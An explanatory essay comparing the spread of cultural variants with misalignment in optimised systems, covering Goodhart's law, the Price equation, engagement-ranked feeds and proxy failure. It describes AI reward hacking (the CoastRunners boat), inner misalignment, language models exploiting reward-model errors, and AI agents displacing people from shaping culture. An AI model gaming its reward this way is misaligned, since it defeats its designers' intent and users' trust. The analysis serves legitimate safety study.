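# Memetic selection and its analogy with misalignment in optimised systems

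## Memes, proxies and the comparison between them

Memetic selection is the process by which some ideas, stories, phrases, practices and styles become common while others fade, because people copy some more than others. Misalignment, a term from research on artificial intelligence, is a gap between what a system pursues or produces and what its designers or users want. Several writers on AI safety have compared the two. A machine trained on a flawed measure of what its makers want can score very well and still do the wrong thing. These writers argue that a story can similarly spread very well and still be false, or bad for the people who spread it. Both subjects are relevant to social media, where many platforms choose the posts each person sees using machine learning trained on people's reactions to earlier posts.

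Within hours of the murders in the English town of Southport on 29 July 2024, for example, posts were circulating that called the killer a Muslim asylum seeker and gave him a false name. The police announced the next day that the name was wrong, though the law limited what else they could release. The correction then competed with the inflammatory falsehood for the same readers. According to the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), false or unfounded claims about the attacker had drawn 155 million impressions on X by 9 August, and the false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's search suggestions.

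An impression is one display of a post, so the figure does not measure belief. Without a matching count for the police statement, it also cannot show how much further the falsehood spread than the correction. The correction gave people less to retell, because it did little more than reject a name, while the rumour offered a culprit and a group to be angry with. One witness, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, doubted that the platform was mainly to blame, and asked the committee whether anyone would have blamed pigeons if they had carried the message.

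### Variants, copying and fitness

The rumour and the correction were rival cultural variants. A cultural variant, or meme, is an idea, story, phrase, practice or style that people can pass on and that competes with alternatives. A host is a person or AI model that holds a variant and can pass it on. Selection requires variation between versions, hosts that copy them, and a link between their differences and how often hosts copy each one. Cultural fitness is the rate at which hosts copy a variant, relative to its rivals.

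Small differences in that rate compound. Suppose that everyone who hears an outraged version of a story tells three new people, everyone who hears a sober version tells two, and one person starts each. In the fifth round of telling, 243 people hear the outraged version and 32 hear the sober one. The sober version is still growing, but its share of the new hearers has fallen from a half to about 12 per cent. The sum does not depend on which version is true, or on what either does to the people who hear it. (Real cases are less tidy, and some theorists think the notion of cultural fitness is beyond repair. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend it as coherent.)

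The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Fellow Darwinians had tried to explain customs such as religion by their survival advantage to people or groups. Dawkins thought they had overlooked the possibility that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself". Whatever gets people to copy a trait will make it common, whether or not the trait benefits them.

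Dawkins listed three qualities of a successful replicator (anything that gets copied): longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. Fecundity, the number of copies, mattered much more to him than how long any single copy lasted. He admitted that his case for memes was shaky on fidelity, since people alter most of what they pass on. In his account, memes compete mainly for time. A brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, so whatever holds a person's attention keeps something else out.

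The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that a trait can spread through a population even while it lowers its carriers' biological fitness, because people learn from peers and authority figures as well as from parents. Dawkins used celibacy as an illustration. A gene for celibacy would die out almost at once, but a rule of celibacy could spread if unmarried priests have more time and influence to spend on teaching boys the religion that contains it. He offered this as a supposition, but the mechanism is sound.

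A more everyday example, from a note Dawkins added in 1989, shows people copying a mistake that none of them prefers. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", yet nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins guessed that the "s" and "k" sounds in "sake" carry across a crowded room. A child who doesn't know the words picks up the loudest version and sings that next time. This is close to what researchers call a content bias, a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others, and here it acts before people form a preference.

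Dawkins used "selfish" as shorthand for what selection tends to leave behind, and did not mean that a meme has purposes. In the 1989 notes he called his designs on human culture "modest almost to vanishing point", and he was unsure whether culture could support a Darwinian process at all. Other schools doubt that copying is the right starting point. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes one that studies cultural attraction, in which people rebuild what they hear towards certain forms. Versions then resemble each other more through this reconstruction than through copying.

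### Targets, proxies and two kinds of misalignment

The target is what someone wants from a system. Engineers can seldom measure the target directly, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in that selection or training acts on.

The standard example comes from a boat-racing game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to more of it. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on the game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting blocks along the route and none for progress round the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The trained boat scored about 20 per cent more on average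 than human players by circling in a lagoon and knocking over three blocks just as they reappeared, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

The training itself had worked. DeepMind (2020), later discussing the same boat, wrote that the points for blocks had changed which policy was optimal, so going round in circles was now the correct solution to the problem as posed. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a specified reward in ways its designer did not intend. OpenAI added that easily measured proxies often work well. But a proxy that works under light use can fail under heavy optimisation, when a search finds unusual cases in which a high score does not achieve the intended purpose.

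The general observation is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone, or something, optimises it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that social scientists know nearly the same idea as Campbell's law, and gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make people happy and counts smiling faces to see how it is doing. Smiles are decent evidence of happiness until the system starts working to produce them. (Theorists distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which differ in why the measure and the target part company.)

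A trained system can go wrong in two places, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Outer alignment means making the loss function, the formula that scores a model during training, match the human goal, and inner alignment means making the objective that the model ends up pursuing match the loss function.

The boat is a case of outer misalignment, because the points were the wrong thing to reward. Inner misalignment can occur even when the reward is right. If a program is correctly rewarded for finding the way out of mazes, but every training maze has a sign at the exit, the program may learn to head for signs. It would still perform perfectly in training, and the fault would show only when someone moved the sign. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar pair of gaps: the learning objective is at best a proxy for the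 true goal, and the trained system does not fully satisfy even the learning objective. However, a system can fall short of an objective without pursuing a different one, and only pursuing a different one is inner misalignment in Hubinger's sense.

### Ranking, creating and copying

Saying that "the algorithm" made a falsehood go viral conflates three processes: a platform's software ranks posts, the people who write them learn what gets a response, and a population copies some variants more than others.

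The ordering is the easiest to describe, because somebody wrote it down. Engagement means measured reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, and engagement-based ranking orders a feed by predicted engagement. X has published code for its "For You" feed. For each post that a user might see, a neural network predicts the probability of various actions, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of these predictions:

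$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each action counts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press account of the January 2026 release, reports positive weights for actions such as likes and replies and negative ones for blocks and reports. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for a like, 2 for a reply and −5 for a report. A pleasant post that a given reader would like with probability 0.10, reply to with probability 0.02 and report with probability 0.001 scores 0.135. A provocative one, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.005, scores 0.235 and ranks higher in the feed. The formula counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one, so the provocative post scores higher even if all its extra replies are furious.

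The choice of which reactions to include in the sum affects what gets promoted. When Twitter (now X) published an earlier version of its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the apparent absence of passive signals, such as pausing over a post, because rewarding them promotes material people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. It also approved of the heavy weight on "not interested" clicks. Those clicks come closest to a stated preference, which is what users say they want to see when asked, as opposed to what they engage with.

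The people who write the posts are learning too. Shortly after X released its code, tang-vu published *The X Scoring System Explained*, a guide to "maximizing your reach" that goes through the scoring formula term by term. Most creators presumably learn by noticing which of their posts did well and writing more like them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the digital advertising market rewards people for making content that performs well on social media, which gives creators more reason to learn. Creators do have objectives, but each has their own, so a comedian, a party activist and a spammer may all discover that anger gets replies and use it for different ends.

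In 2016 Eric Tucker, who ran a marketing company in Austin, Texas, and had about 40 Twitter followers, tweeted that buses were bringing in paid demonstrators to protest against Donald Trump. The buses were shuttles for a software conference. Pixel Envy's *A Case Study of a Viral Fake News Story* quotes the New York Times's count of at least 16,000 shares on Twitter and more than 350,000 on Facebook. In Fox 10 Phoenix's *Austin man says sorry for posting misleading anti-Trump protester Tweet*, Tucker said he "hadn't really fact checked at all". With so few followers, he is unlikely to have been writing for an audience. The claim spread because thousands of people each decided to pass it on, without anyone aiming for the total.

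Ranking may well have helped Tucker's tweet spread, but the share counts don't show how much. "For the sake of auld lang syne" became dominant without any feed, so copying can favour a variant without software. Where all three processes are present, they feed into one another. Software shows people more of what drew reactions, creators imitate the successes, and readers' reactions to the imitations become new training data. Jansson similarly describes recommendation algorithms as products of culture that now influence it by automatically filtering and recombining information. However, only the ranking algorithm has an explicit objective, which an engineer could find in the code and change.

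### The analogy and its two forms

The comparison matches up terms like this:

| | Culture | Trained machine | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Cultural variant | Policy | Post |
| What favours some versions over others | Copying by hosts | Reward | Predicted engagement |
| What people want from it | Human good | Designer's intent | Posts that users would endorse on reflection |

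In its weak form, the analogy is a claim about the right-hand column. Feeds that rank by engagement optimise a proxy that diverges from what users want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that when such a filter sits between people who are trying to work out what they value, it can tilt which ideas become prominent "in a direction no one selected and few would endorse", without any AI seizing control. In Hubinger's terms this would be outer misalignment, and explaining it requires no theory of memes.

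The weak form concerns the users' target, which needs to be distinguished from the company's. Most social media companies make their money from advertising, so engagement may be a good proxy for their revenue. The same feed could therefore be fairly well aligned with its owner but badly aligned with its users.

The strong form of the analogy is that culture itself is a misaligned optimiser, with or without ranked feeds. An early version came out of the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, where Farlow, Rush and Ceruti started from a familiar comparison between evolution and machine training. Evolution selects for passing on genes, but people also pursue sex with contraception, which looks like an inner alignment failure. To evolution's objective and people's own, they added a third, the "memetic objective", under which ideas spread, possibly at the expense of the other two. They thought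 religion, their main example, might serve the other objectives in one century and conflict with them in another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more qualified case. It argues that natural selection favours reproduction rather than animal welfare, and that cultural evolution likewise "doesn't inherently optimize for human thriving". It is hard to call culture misaligned when it has no designer whose intentions it could depart from. The paper deals with this difficulty by defining alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, a definition that applies to societies as well as software.

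By that standard they judge culture to have been *somewhat* aligned so far. Ideas have always needed human hosts, and a community whose ideas badly undermined it tended to lose out to others, so those ideas tended to disappear too. They worry that AI systems which can create, choose and pass on ideas would remove the need for human hosts, and so remove this limit on harm. *Memetic Capture* (2026) names the end state of this process, in which AI agents have displaced people from making, selecting and contesting culture, culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

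Either form can occur without the other. A platform could rank posts by a bad proxy in a culture that otherwise serves its members well. If Dawkins was right about celibacy, a culture without any platforms can still favour practices only because they spread well.

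## The mathematics shared by selection and proxy optimisation

Both forms of the analogy depend on whether the variants that spread fastest are also the ones worth having. In 1970 George Price published an equation that makes this question exact. He developed it to describe natural selection, but it works just as well for jokes, rumours and posts in a ranked feed.

### The Price equation

Give each variant two numbers. Its copying rate, $w$, is the number of copies it leaves in the next round of telling. Its value, $v$, is how good it is for the people who hold it, on any scale one likes. The average value in the population then changes by

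$$\Delta \bar v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, v)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta v)}{\bar w}$$

A bar or an $\mathrm{E}$ marks an average, and $\Delta v$ is the difference in value between a variant's copies and the original. The change in average value is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term, divided by the mean copying rate. The selection term is the covariance of copying rate with value, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, v)$, which is positive if variants with high copying rates tend to have high values and negative if they tend to have low ones. The transmission term is the average change in value that copying introduces, with each variant weighted by its copying rate.

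The derivation takes two lines. A variant contributes $w$ copies to the next round, each with value $v + \Delta v$, so the new average is $\mathrm{E}[w(v + \Delta v)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average, $\bar v$, leaves $[\mathrm{E}(wv) - \bar w \bar v]/\bar w$ plus the transmission term, and $\mathrm{E}(wv) - \bar w \bar v$ is the covariance of $w$ and $v$. The derivation uses no biology, and Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, points out that the equation applies to anything that evolves and suggests using it for the cash flow of competing businesses.

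In a hypothetical population, three variants are equally common: a sober report, a joke and a piece of outrage. People copy the outrage most, and it is the only variant that harms them.

| Variant | Copying rate $w$ | Value $v$ | Share at start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 2 | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| Joke | 2 | 3 | 33% | 33% | 29% |
| Outrage | 3 | −2 | 33% | 50% | 64% |

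The average value starts at 1. The covariance is −1.33 and the mean copying rate is 2, so the average falls by 0.67 to 0.33. After another round it is −0.29, and it keeps falling towards −2 as outrage replaces the rest.

If the joke and the outrage swap copying rates and everything else stays the same, the average value rises from 1 to 1.17, then to 1.5, and approaches 3. People still copy just as selectively as before, and nobody chooses a variant for its value in either case.

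Both versions assume perfect copies. Go back to the original copying rates, but let people soften the outrage as they retell it, so that its copies are worth −1 instead of −2. The transmission term is now +0.5, and the first round ends at 0.83 instead of 0.33. If they softened it to −0.5, the average would rise above its starting point despite the unfavourable selection. This is where cultural attraction enters the arithmetic: if people rebuild what they hear towards a milder form, the rebuilding can offset what selection does. (It can also make things worse, if they rebuild towards a nastier one.)

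So selection lowers average value only when copying rate and value have a negative covariance, which copying alone does not guarantee. Anyone who claims that culture selects against human good therefore needs evidence that this covariance is negative for particular kinds of content and audiences.

The Price equation cannot supply that evidence because it is an accounting identity, true of any two successive populations, including made-up ones. Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, warns that this makes it tempting to treat one side of the equation as an explanation of the other. In one of his examples, one parent carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other lacks it and has none. The equation balances, and its regression slope of fitness on the gene is 2, but two individuals are too few to show what the gene does. Similarly, comparing one furious post that has 10,000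 shares with one calm post that has ten would not show whether fury drives sharing. To find out what drives copying, a researcher has to fit and test a statistical model with enough data.

A forecast also needs a reason to think the covariance will persist. Even with fixed copying rates, the covariance in the example above moves from −1.33 to −1.44, and it eventually approaches zero once little except outrage is left. Real copying rates are not fixed either, since an audience can get bored.

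### Four ways for a measure to fail

An engagement-ranked feed does the same kind of reweighting. Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlated with the target in the past, so the covariance started out positive. Goodhart's law is about what happens to that covariance after the proxy is chosen. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect.

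Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure selects partly for luck. If an editor reprints the year's ten most-shared essays, those essays will be both better and luckier than average, so they will probably do less well the second time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among people who watch videos for up to an hour in the evening, longer viewing probably means that they like the videos more. Someone still watching at four in the morning may be unable to stop. A recommender that learned from ordinary evenings and then maximises viewing time will push people towards watching that late. The relationship can break down because the designer's rule was a simplification that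 only fitted ordinary cases, or because extreme cases work differently.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure instead of on what produces it. Laughter from a studio audience is decent evidence that a comedy is funny, but a producer who adds recorded laughter doesn't make the jokes any funnier. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. They also describe a subtler case, in which someone builds so many windmills at a windy site that the windmills alter the wind, so the measurements used to choose the site no longer apply.

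Adversarial Goodhart needs other people with aims of their own. If a chart ranks songs by the number of streams, fans can leave a song playing all night with the sound off to raise its rank. In the best-known story, which Manheim and Garrabrant qualify with "supposedly", a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Campbell's law fits this form of Goodhart most closely, since it concerns people corrupting an indicator because others use it for decisions.

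These types often occur together but have different requirements. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so something like them could arise in a culture that nobody runs, if we treat human good as the culture's target. The other two require people who act on the measure, so they are more likely on a platform with a published formula and many creators trying to score well on it.

### When a noisy proxy still works

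Hard optimisation of an imperfect proxy need not end badly, though people often take Goodhart's law to mean that it will. In the simplest mathematical counterexample, the proxy is $U = V + X$, where the target $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. The expected value of $V$ for an item that scores $u$ is then $\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$, which keeps rising as $u$ rises.

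Define

$$k = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

and consider the remainder $V - kU$. Its covariance with $U$ is $\sigma_V^2 - k(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2)$, which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the score carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero whatever $u$ is. It follows that

$$\mathrm{E}(V \mid U = u) = ku$$

The constant $k$ lies between 0 and 1. If the target and the error have equal variance, $k$ is 1/2, so a post that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and one that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. If the error has nine times the variance of the target, $k$ is 1/10 and the same posts have expected values of 0.4 and 0.6. The gain is smaller, but a higher score still means a higher expected value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) calls such a proxy "inefficient, but it's not doomed". The Price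 equation leads to the same conclusion, because if copying rate rises in proportion to $U$, its covariance with $V$ is a positive multiple of $\sigma_V^2$, however large the error.

### Heavy tails

Much of this good news comes from the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Among normal values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach five. The most likely way for an item to get a very high score is therefore to combine a fairly high target with a fairly high error.

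In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decline. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target is not, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error, with little contribution from the target.

In a crude invented example, the quality of posts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A post's score equals its quality, except that one post in a thousand, regardless of quality, gains 100 points because a celebrity notices it. Choosing every post that scores above 1 gives an average quality of 1.52. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the average to 2.27, but at 3 it falls to 1.89. At 4 it is 0.13, because nearly all the posts above the threshold are ones the celebrity noticed. At 50, only those posts remain, and their average quality is 0, the same as if posts were chosen at random.

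Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this. If error and target are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected target returns to its unselected average as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the target has no upper bound, the expected target instead grows without limit. Two proxies that look equally accurate on everyday items could therefore have opposite effects under strong selection.

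They are mainly concerned with how language models are trained. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty does not guarantee protection if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before except that one answer in a million gets a score of ten million from the reward model. Its average reward would rise by about ten, though its measured drift could be tiny and its answers no more useful.

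They then tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that these models read) and 16,000 strings that a chat model wrote. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extremely high rewards, but the best they found were far too improbable, and not rewarding enough, to be worth exploiting. So catastrophic Goodhart was only a theoretical possibility for those reward models. Accidents of timing and celebrity attention make it plausible that the errors in engagement as a measure of value have heavy tails, but the theorems don't establish whether they do.

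### Falling below the starting point

In the celebrity example, extreme selection loses all its earlier gains, but the result is never worse on average than choosing at random. The same lower bound holds whenever the error is independent of the target. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at some value $x$, requiring $V + x$ to exceed a threshold $t$ is the same as requiring $V$ to exceed $t - x$. This discards only the lowest values of $V$, so it cannot reduce the average. Since this is true for each value of the error, it is also true when averaging over all of them.

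Independent noise alone therefore can't make selection worse than random. Selection can do worse if, for example, the error varies more for bad items than for good ones. Suppose that half of all posts are good, worth +1, and always score 1. The other half are bad, worth −1, and a coin toss adds 10 to their score or subtracts 10. The score is unbiased, because the errors on the bad posts average zero. But every post that scores above 5 is bad, so selecting those posts lowers the average value from 0 to −1. Something similar would happen if careful reports reliably reached a modest audience, while malicious rumours usually reached few people but occasionally reached a huge number.

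The other possibility is a trade-off. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Rewarding the number of nails does no harm if the factory can respond only by buying more machines, but it does harm if the factory can also shrink the mould, because that trades size for number.

A reader's comment under the essay reduces this to two variables. Someone wants to maximise $x + y$ but can measure only $x$, and limited resources keep $x^2 + y^2$ at or below 2. For a news writer, $x$ might be how gripping a story is and $y$ how accurate it is. A lazy writer who starts at $x = y = 0.5$ can make the story more gripping without changing its accuracy, which raises the total. The best attainable point is $x = y = 1$, with a total of 2. From there, a writer can raise $x$ only by lowering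 $y$, and maximising $x$ leaves $y$ at zero and the total at 1.41.

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems are close to this kind of limit, because people quickly make any improvement that requires no sacrifice. I don't think the argument shows that all of them are. For example, a nail factory full of perfectionists might benefit from being told to make more nails.

In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between proxy and target is positive while the proxy can still be improved without sacrificing anything else. It turns negative once the surviving options differ mainly in what they sacrifice to raise the proxy.

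### Users who keep watching

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply this kind of reasoning to online feeds. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

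Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, and they count the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability $q$. Each item it wants is worth $v$ on average, and spending time on any item means giving up $c$, the value the user could have gained by doing something else. Each item also has a probability $p$, which they call "moreishness", of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.

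A visit then has two phases. The user wants to see $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $v - c$. After that the reflective side has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which bring no benefit and cost $c$ each. Putting the phases together gives

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v - c}{1-q} - \frac{pc}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

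If the net value would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away. With $v = 3$, $c = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Average session (items) | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples while the benefit to the user disappears, and then the user abruptly quits. The platform could also have reached an average of six items by offering content that people want more of, which would raise $q$ to 0.83 and leave $p$ at zero. The net value would then be 12, and session length alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

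Moreishness isn't always bad. If more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and net value can rise together for a while before they part. The two can also diverge without any impulsive side, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have done the job. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They suggest that platforms use surveys to find out whether they are serving salad or crisps. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, for example, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. (Field experiments have since measured gaps between engagement and stated preference.)

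The model is theoretical, its numbers are not estimated from data, and one of its assumptions may understate the harm platforms can do. Users in the model correctly foresee how a visit will go, so the worst a platform can do is make them indifferent between visiting and staying away. People who misjudge their own self-control could end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each user separately. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) adds feedback between users, whose reactions determine the ranking and so influence what later users click. Each click adds 1 to a news item's popularity, and each like or share adds a further weight chosen by the platform. Users like or share only items close to their own views, and users with extreme views do so more readily. Under these assumptions, increasing the weight raises engagement, but also polarisation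 and misinformation. Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the distance between what people click on and the truth. In their simulations, raising the weight from 0 to 100 increased average misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6.

The result depends on which users share. If moderate users share as readily as extreme ones, a higher weight still increases engagement, but it now reduces misinformation and polarisation. This reversal assumes that users' views cluster around the truth, so that the most common opinions are also the most accurate. It therefore gives little reason to expect less misinformation on a subject that most people get wrong.

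### Research methods selected by publication count

In the model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), the cultural variants are ways of doing research, the hosts are laboratories, and copying happens when a successful laboratory's students found laboratories of their own. Universities, not software, do the ranking. They hire and promote people partly by counting their papers, so methods that produce more papers leave more copies.

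The model has 100 laboratories. In each time step, a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. It detects a true one with probability 0.8. How often it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one depends on its effort, which runs from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. Journals accept positive results on new hypotheses and reject negative ones. Smaldino and McElreath's formulas imply the following trade-off:

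| Effort | Studies per 100 time steps | True and false positives per 100 studies | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 8 and 4.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 8 and 18 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 and 60 | 68 | 88% |

At the end of each time step, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes. Over a million time steps, effort collapses and most published findings become false, because careless laboratories have more descendants. This happens even though no laboratory in the model cheats or adjusts its methods in response to the incentives. In the Price equation, $w$ is the number of papers, $v$ is their reliability, and the covariance between them is negative.

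Smaldino and McElreath expected critics to argue that repeating earlier studies, or replication, would prevent careless work. They therefore let laboratories publish replications, and a failed replication took away 100 times the credit the original laboratory had earned from the paper. Effort still collapsed. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, it collapsed more slowly but just as completely. Under these rules, careless laboratories might do worse on average than careful ones, but some escape detection by luck and end up with the most credit, and the next generation descends from the laboratories with the most credit.

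Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the paper's model from its written description and found a coding error in the original that had stopped laboratories from using their own replication rates. In the corrected version, laboratories go through a phase of doing almost nothing but sloppy replications before careless new research takes over. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a 2023 correction and left their conclusions unchanged.

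The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, in social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no sign of improving, despite decades of complaints from methodologists. This is consistent with incentives keeping standards low, but power stayed flat, whereas effort in the model falls. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

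Changing one assumption can also reverse the outcome. In the original model, effort never helps a laboratory to publish. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) lets effort also improve the choice of hypotheses, so that laboratories that work harder on theory test more ideas that turn out to be true. In one set of simulations, the proportion of true hypotheses could rise from 1 per cent with minimal effort towards 25 per cent with a great deal. Effort then increased over time and false positives stayed rare, under the same pressure to publish. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not work, because the careless ones still published more. The bad outcome remains stable in this model too, so a field that starts with low enough standards will still reach it.

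## Arguments over whether culture is a misaligned optimiser

Universities count papers because papers have something to do with research. Nobody ever decided that stories should spread according to how often people repeat them. The strong form of the analogy therefore needs an argument that culture drifts away from what is good for people even where no institution keeps score. Pieced together from several writers, the argument goes like this:

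1. People copy some cultural variants more than others, and enough of each variant survives the copying for these differences to add up.
2. The features that get a variant copied are only partly the same as the features that make it good for its hosts.
3. Some variants can therefore gain copies by giving up part of what makes them good, and with enough people producing variants, somebody will hit on them.
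4. Nothing removes such variants as fast as they spread.
5. So culture fills up with variants that spread better, and serve their hosts worse, than the ones they replaced.

### Proxy failure without a schemer

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, some from rats they had bred for the purpose. When the scheme ended, they released the now worthless rats, and the rat population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the story to introduce a general theory of proxy failure, which it applies to governments, brains, animals and machine learning.

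In their terms, a regulator has a goal, or behaves as if it had one, and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi the colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents and the tails were the proxy. There is pressure towards failure when the regulator's feedback affects the agents and there are ways to produce the proxy that don't serve the goal. *Understanding Proxy Failure*, a later simulation study, calls these ways shortcuts. John and colleagues add that shortcuts often seem to be easier for agents than doing what the regulator hoped for.

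The agents need not be people, or even act. In John and colleagues' entry for social media, the regulator is the company, the goal is something like entertainment, the proxy is clicks and time on the platform, and the agents are the videos. Videos have no intentions, but if the company promotes them by viewing time, the ones people watch longest will take over just as if they had been trying to. This supports the third premise, that variants which sacrifice value for more copies will appear, without assuming that anyone wants that result.

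It does not support the fourth premise, that nothing removes them fast enough. John and colleagues stress that a pressure towards failure does not always lead to failure. Some proxies are too closely linked to the goal, causally, for anyone to fake them. In other cases the regulator is under selection. For example, a company that pays its sales staff by the phone call will lose money if they make many short, useless calls, and it must change the scheme or eventually go bankrupt. They expect the most persistent failures where regulators face few such constraints, as in some human institutions. They also concede that nobody has rigorously tested their idea that more complex systems fail more, and that they don't know what a formal model of the whole theory would look like.

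### Competition that nobody can leave

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is about people who can see what is going wrong but can't stop it. He names the process after Moloch, a god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, everyone earns nothing again.

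Alexander argues that when people compete for one thing, anyone who sacrifices some other value to get more of that thing gains an advantage. Rivals have to match the sacrifice or drop out. Eventually everyone has the same relative position as before, but the other value has been lost.

John and colleagues describe how a biologist watched 18 newborn opossums race for 13 teats. Those that lose the race die, so marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forelimbs, at the expense of the rest of the body. Borrowing an argument from the economist Robert Frank, they note that if every newborn had forelimbs half the size, the same ones would win and all would save energy. Unlike marsupials, people can sign a contract to limit this kind of competition, but it doesn't work if only one of them signs. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own, no other university followed,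 students began ranking Princeton lower, and it gave up.

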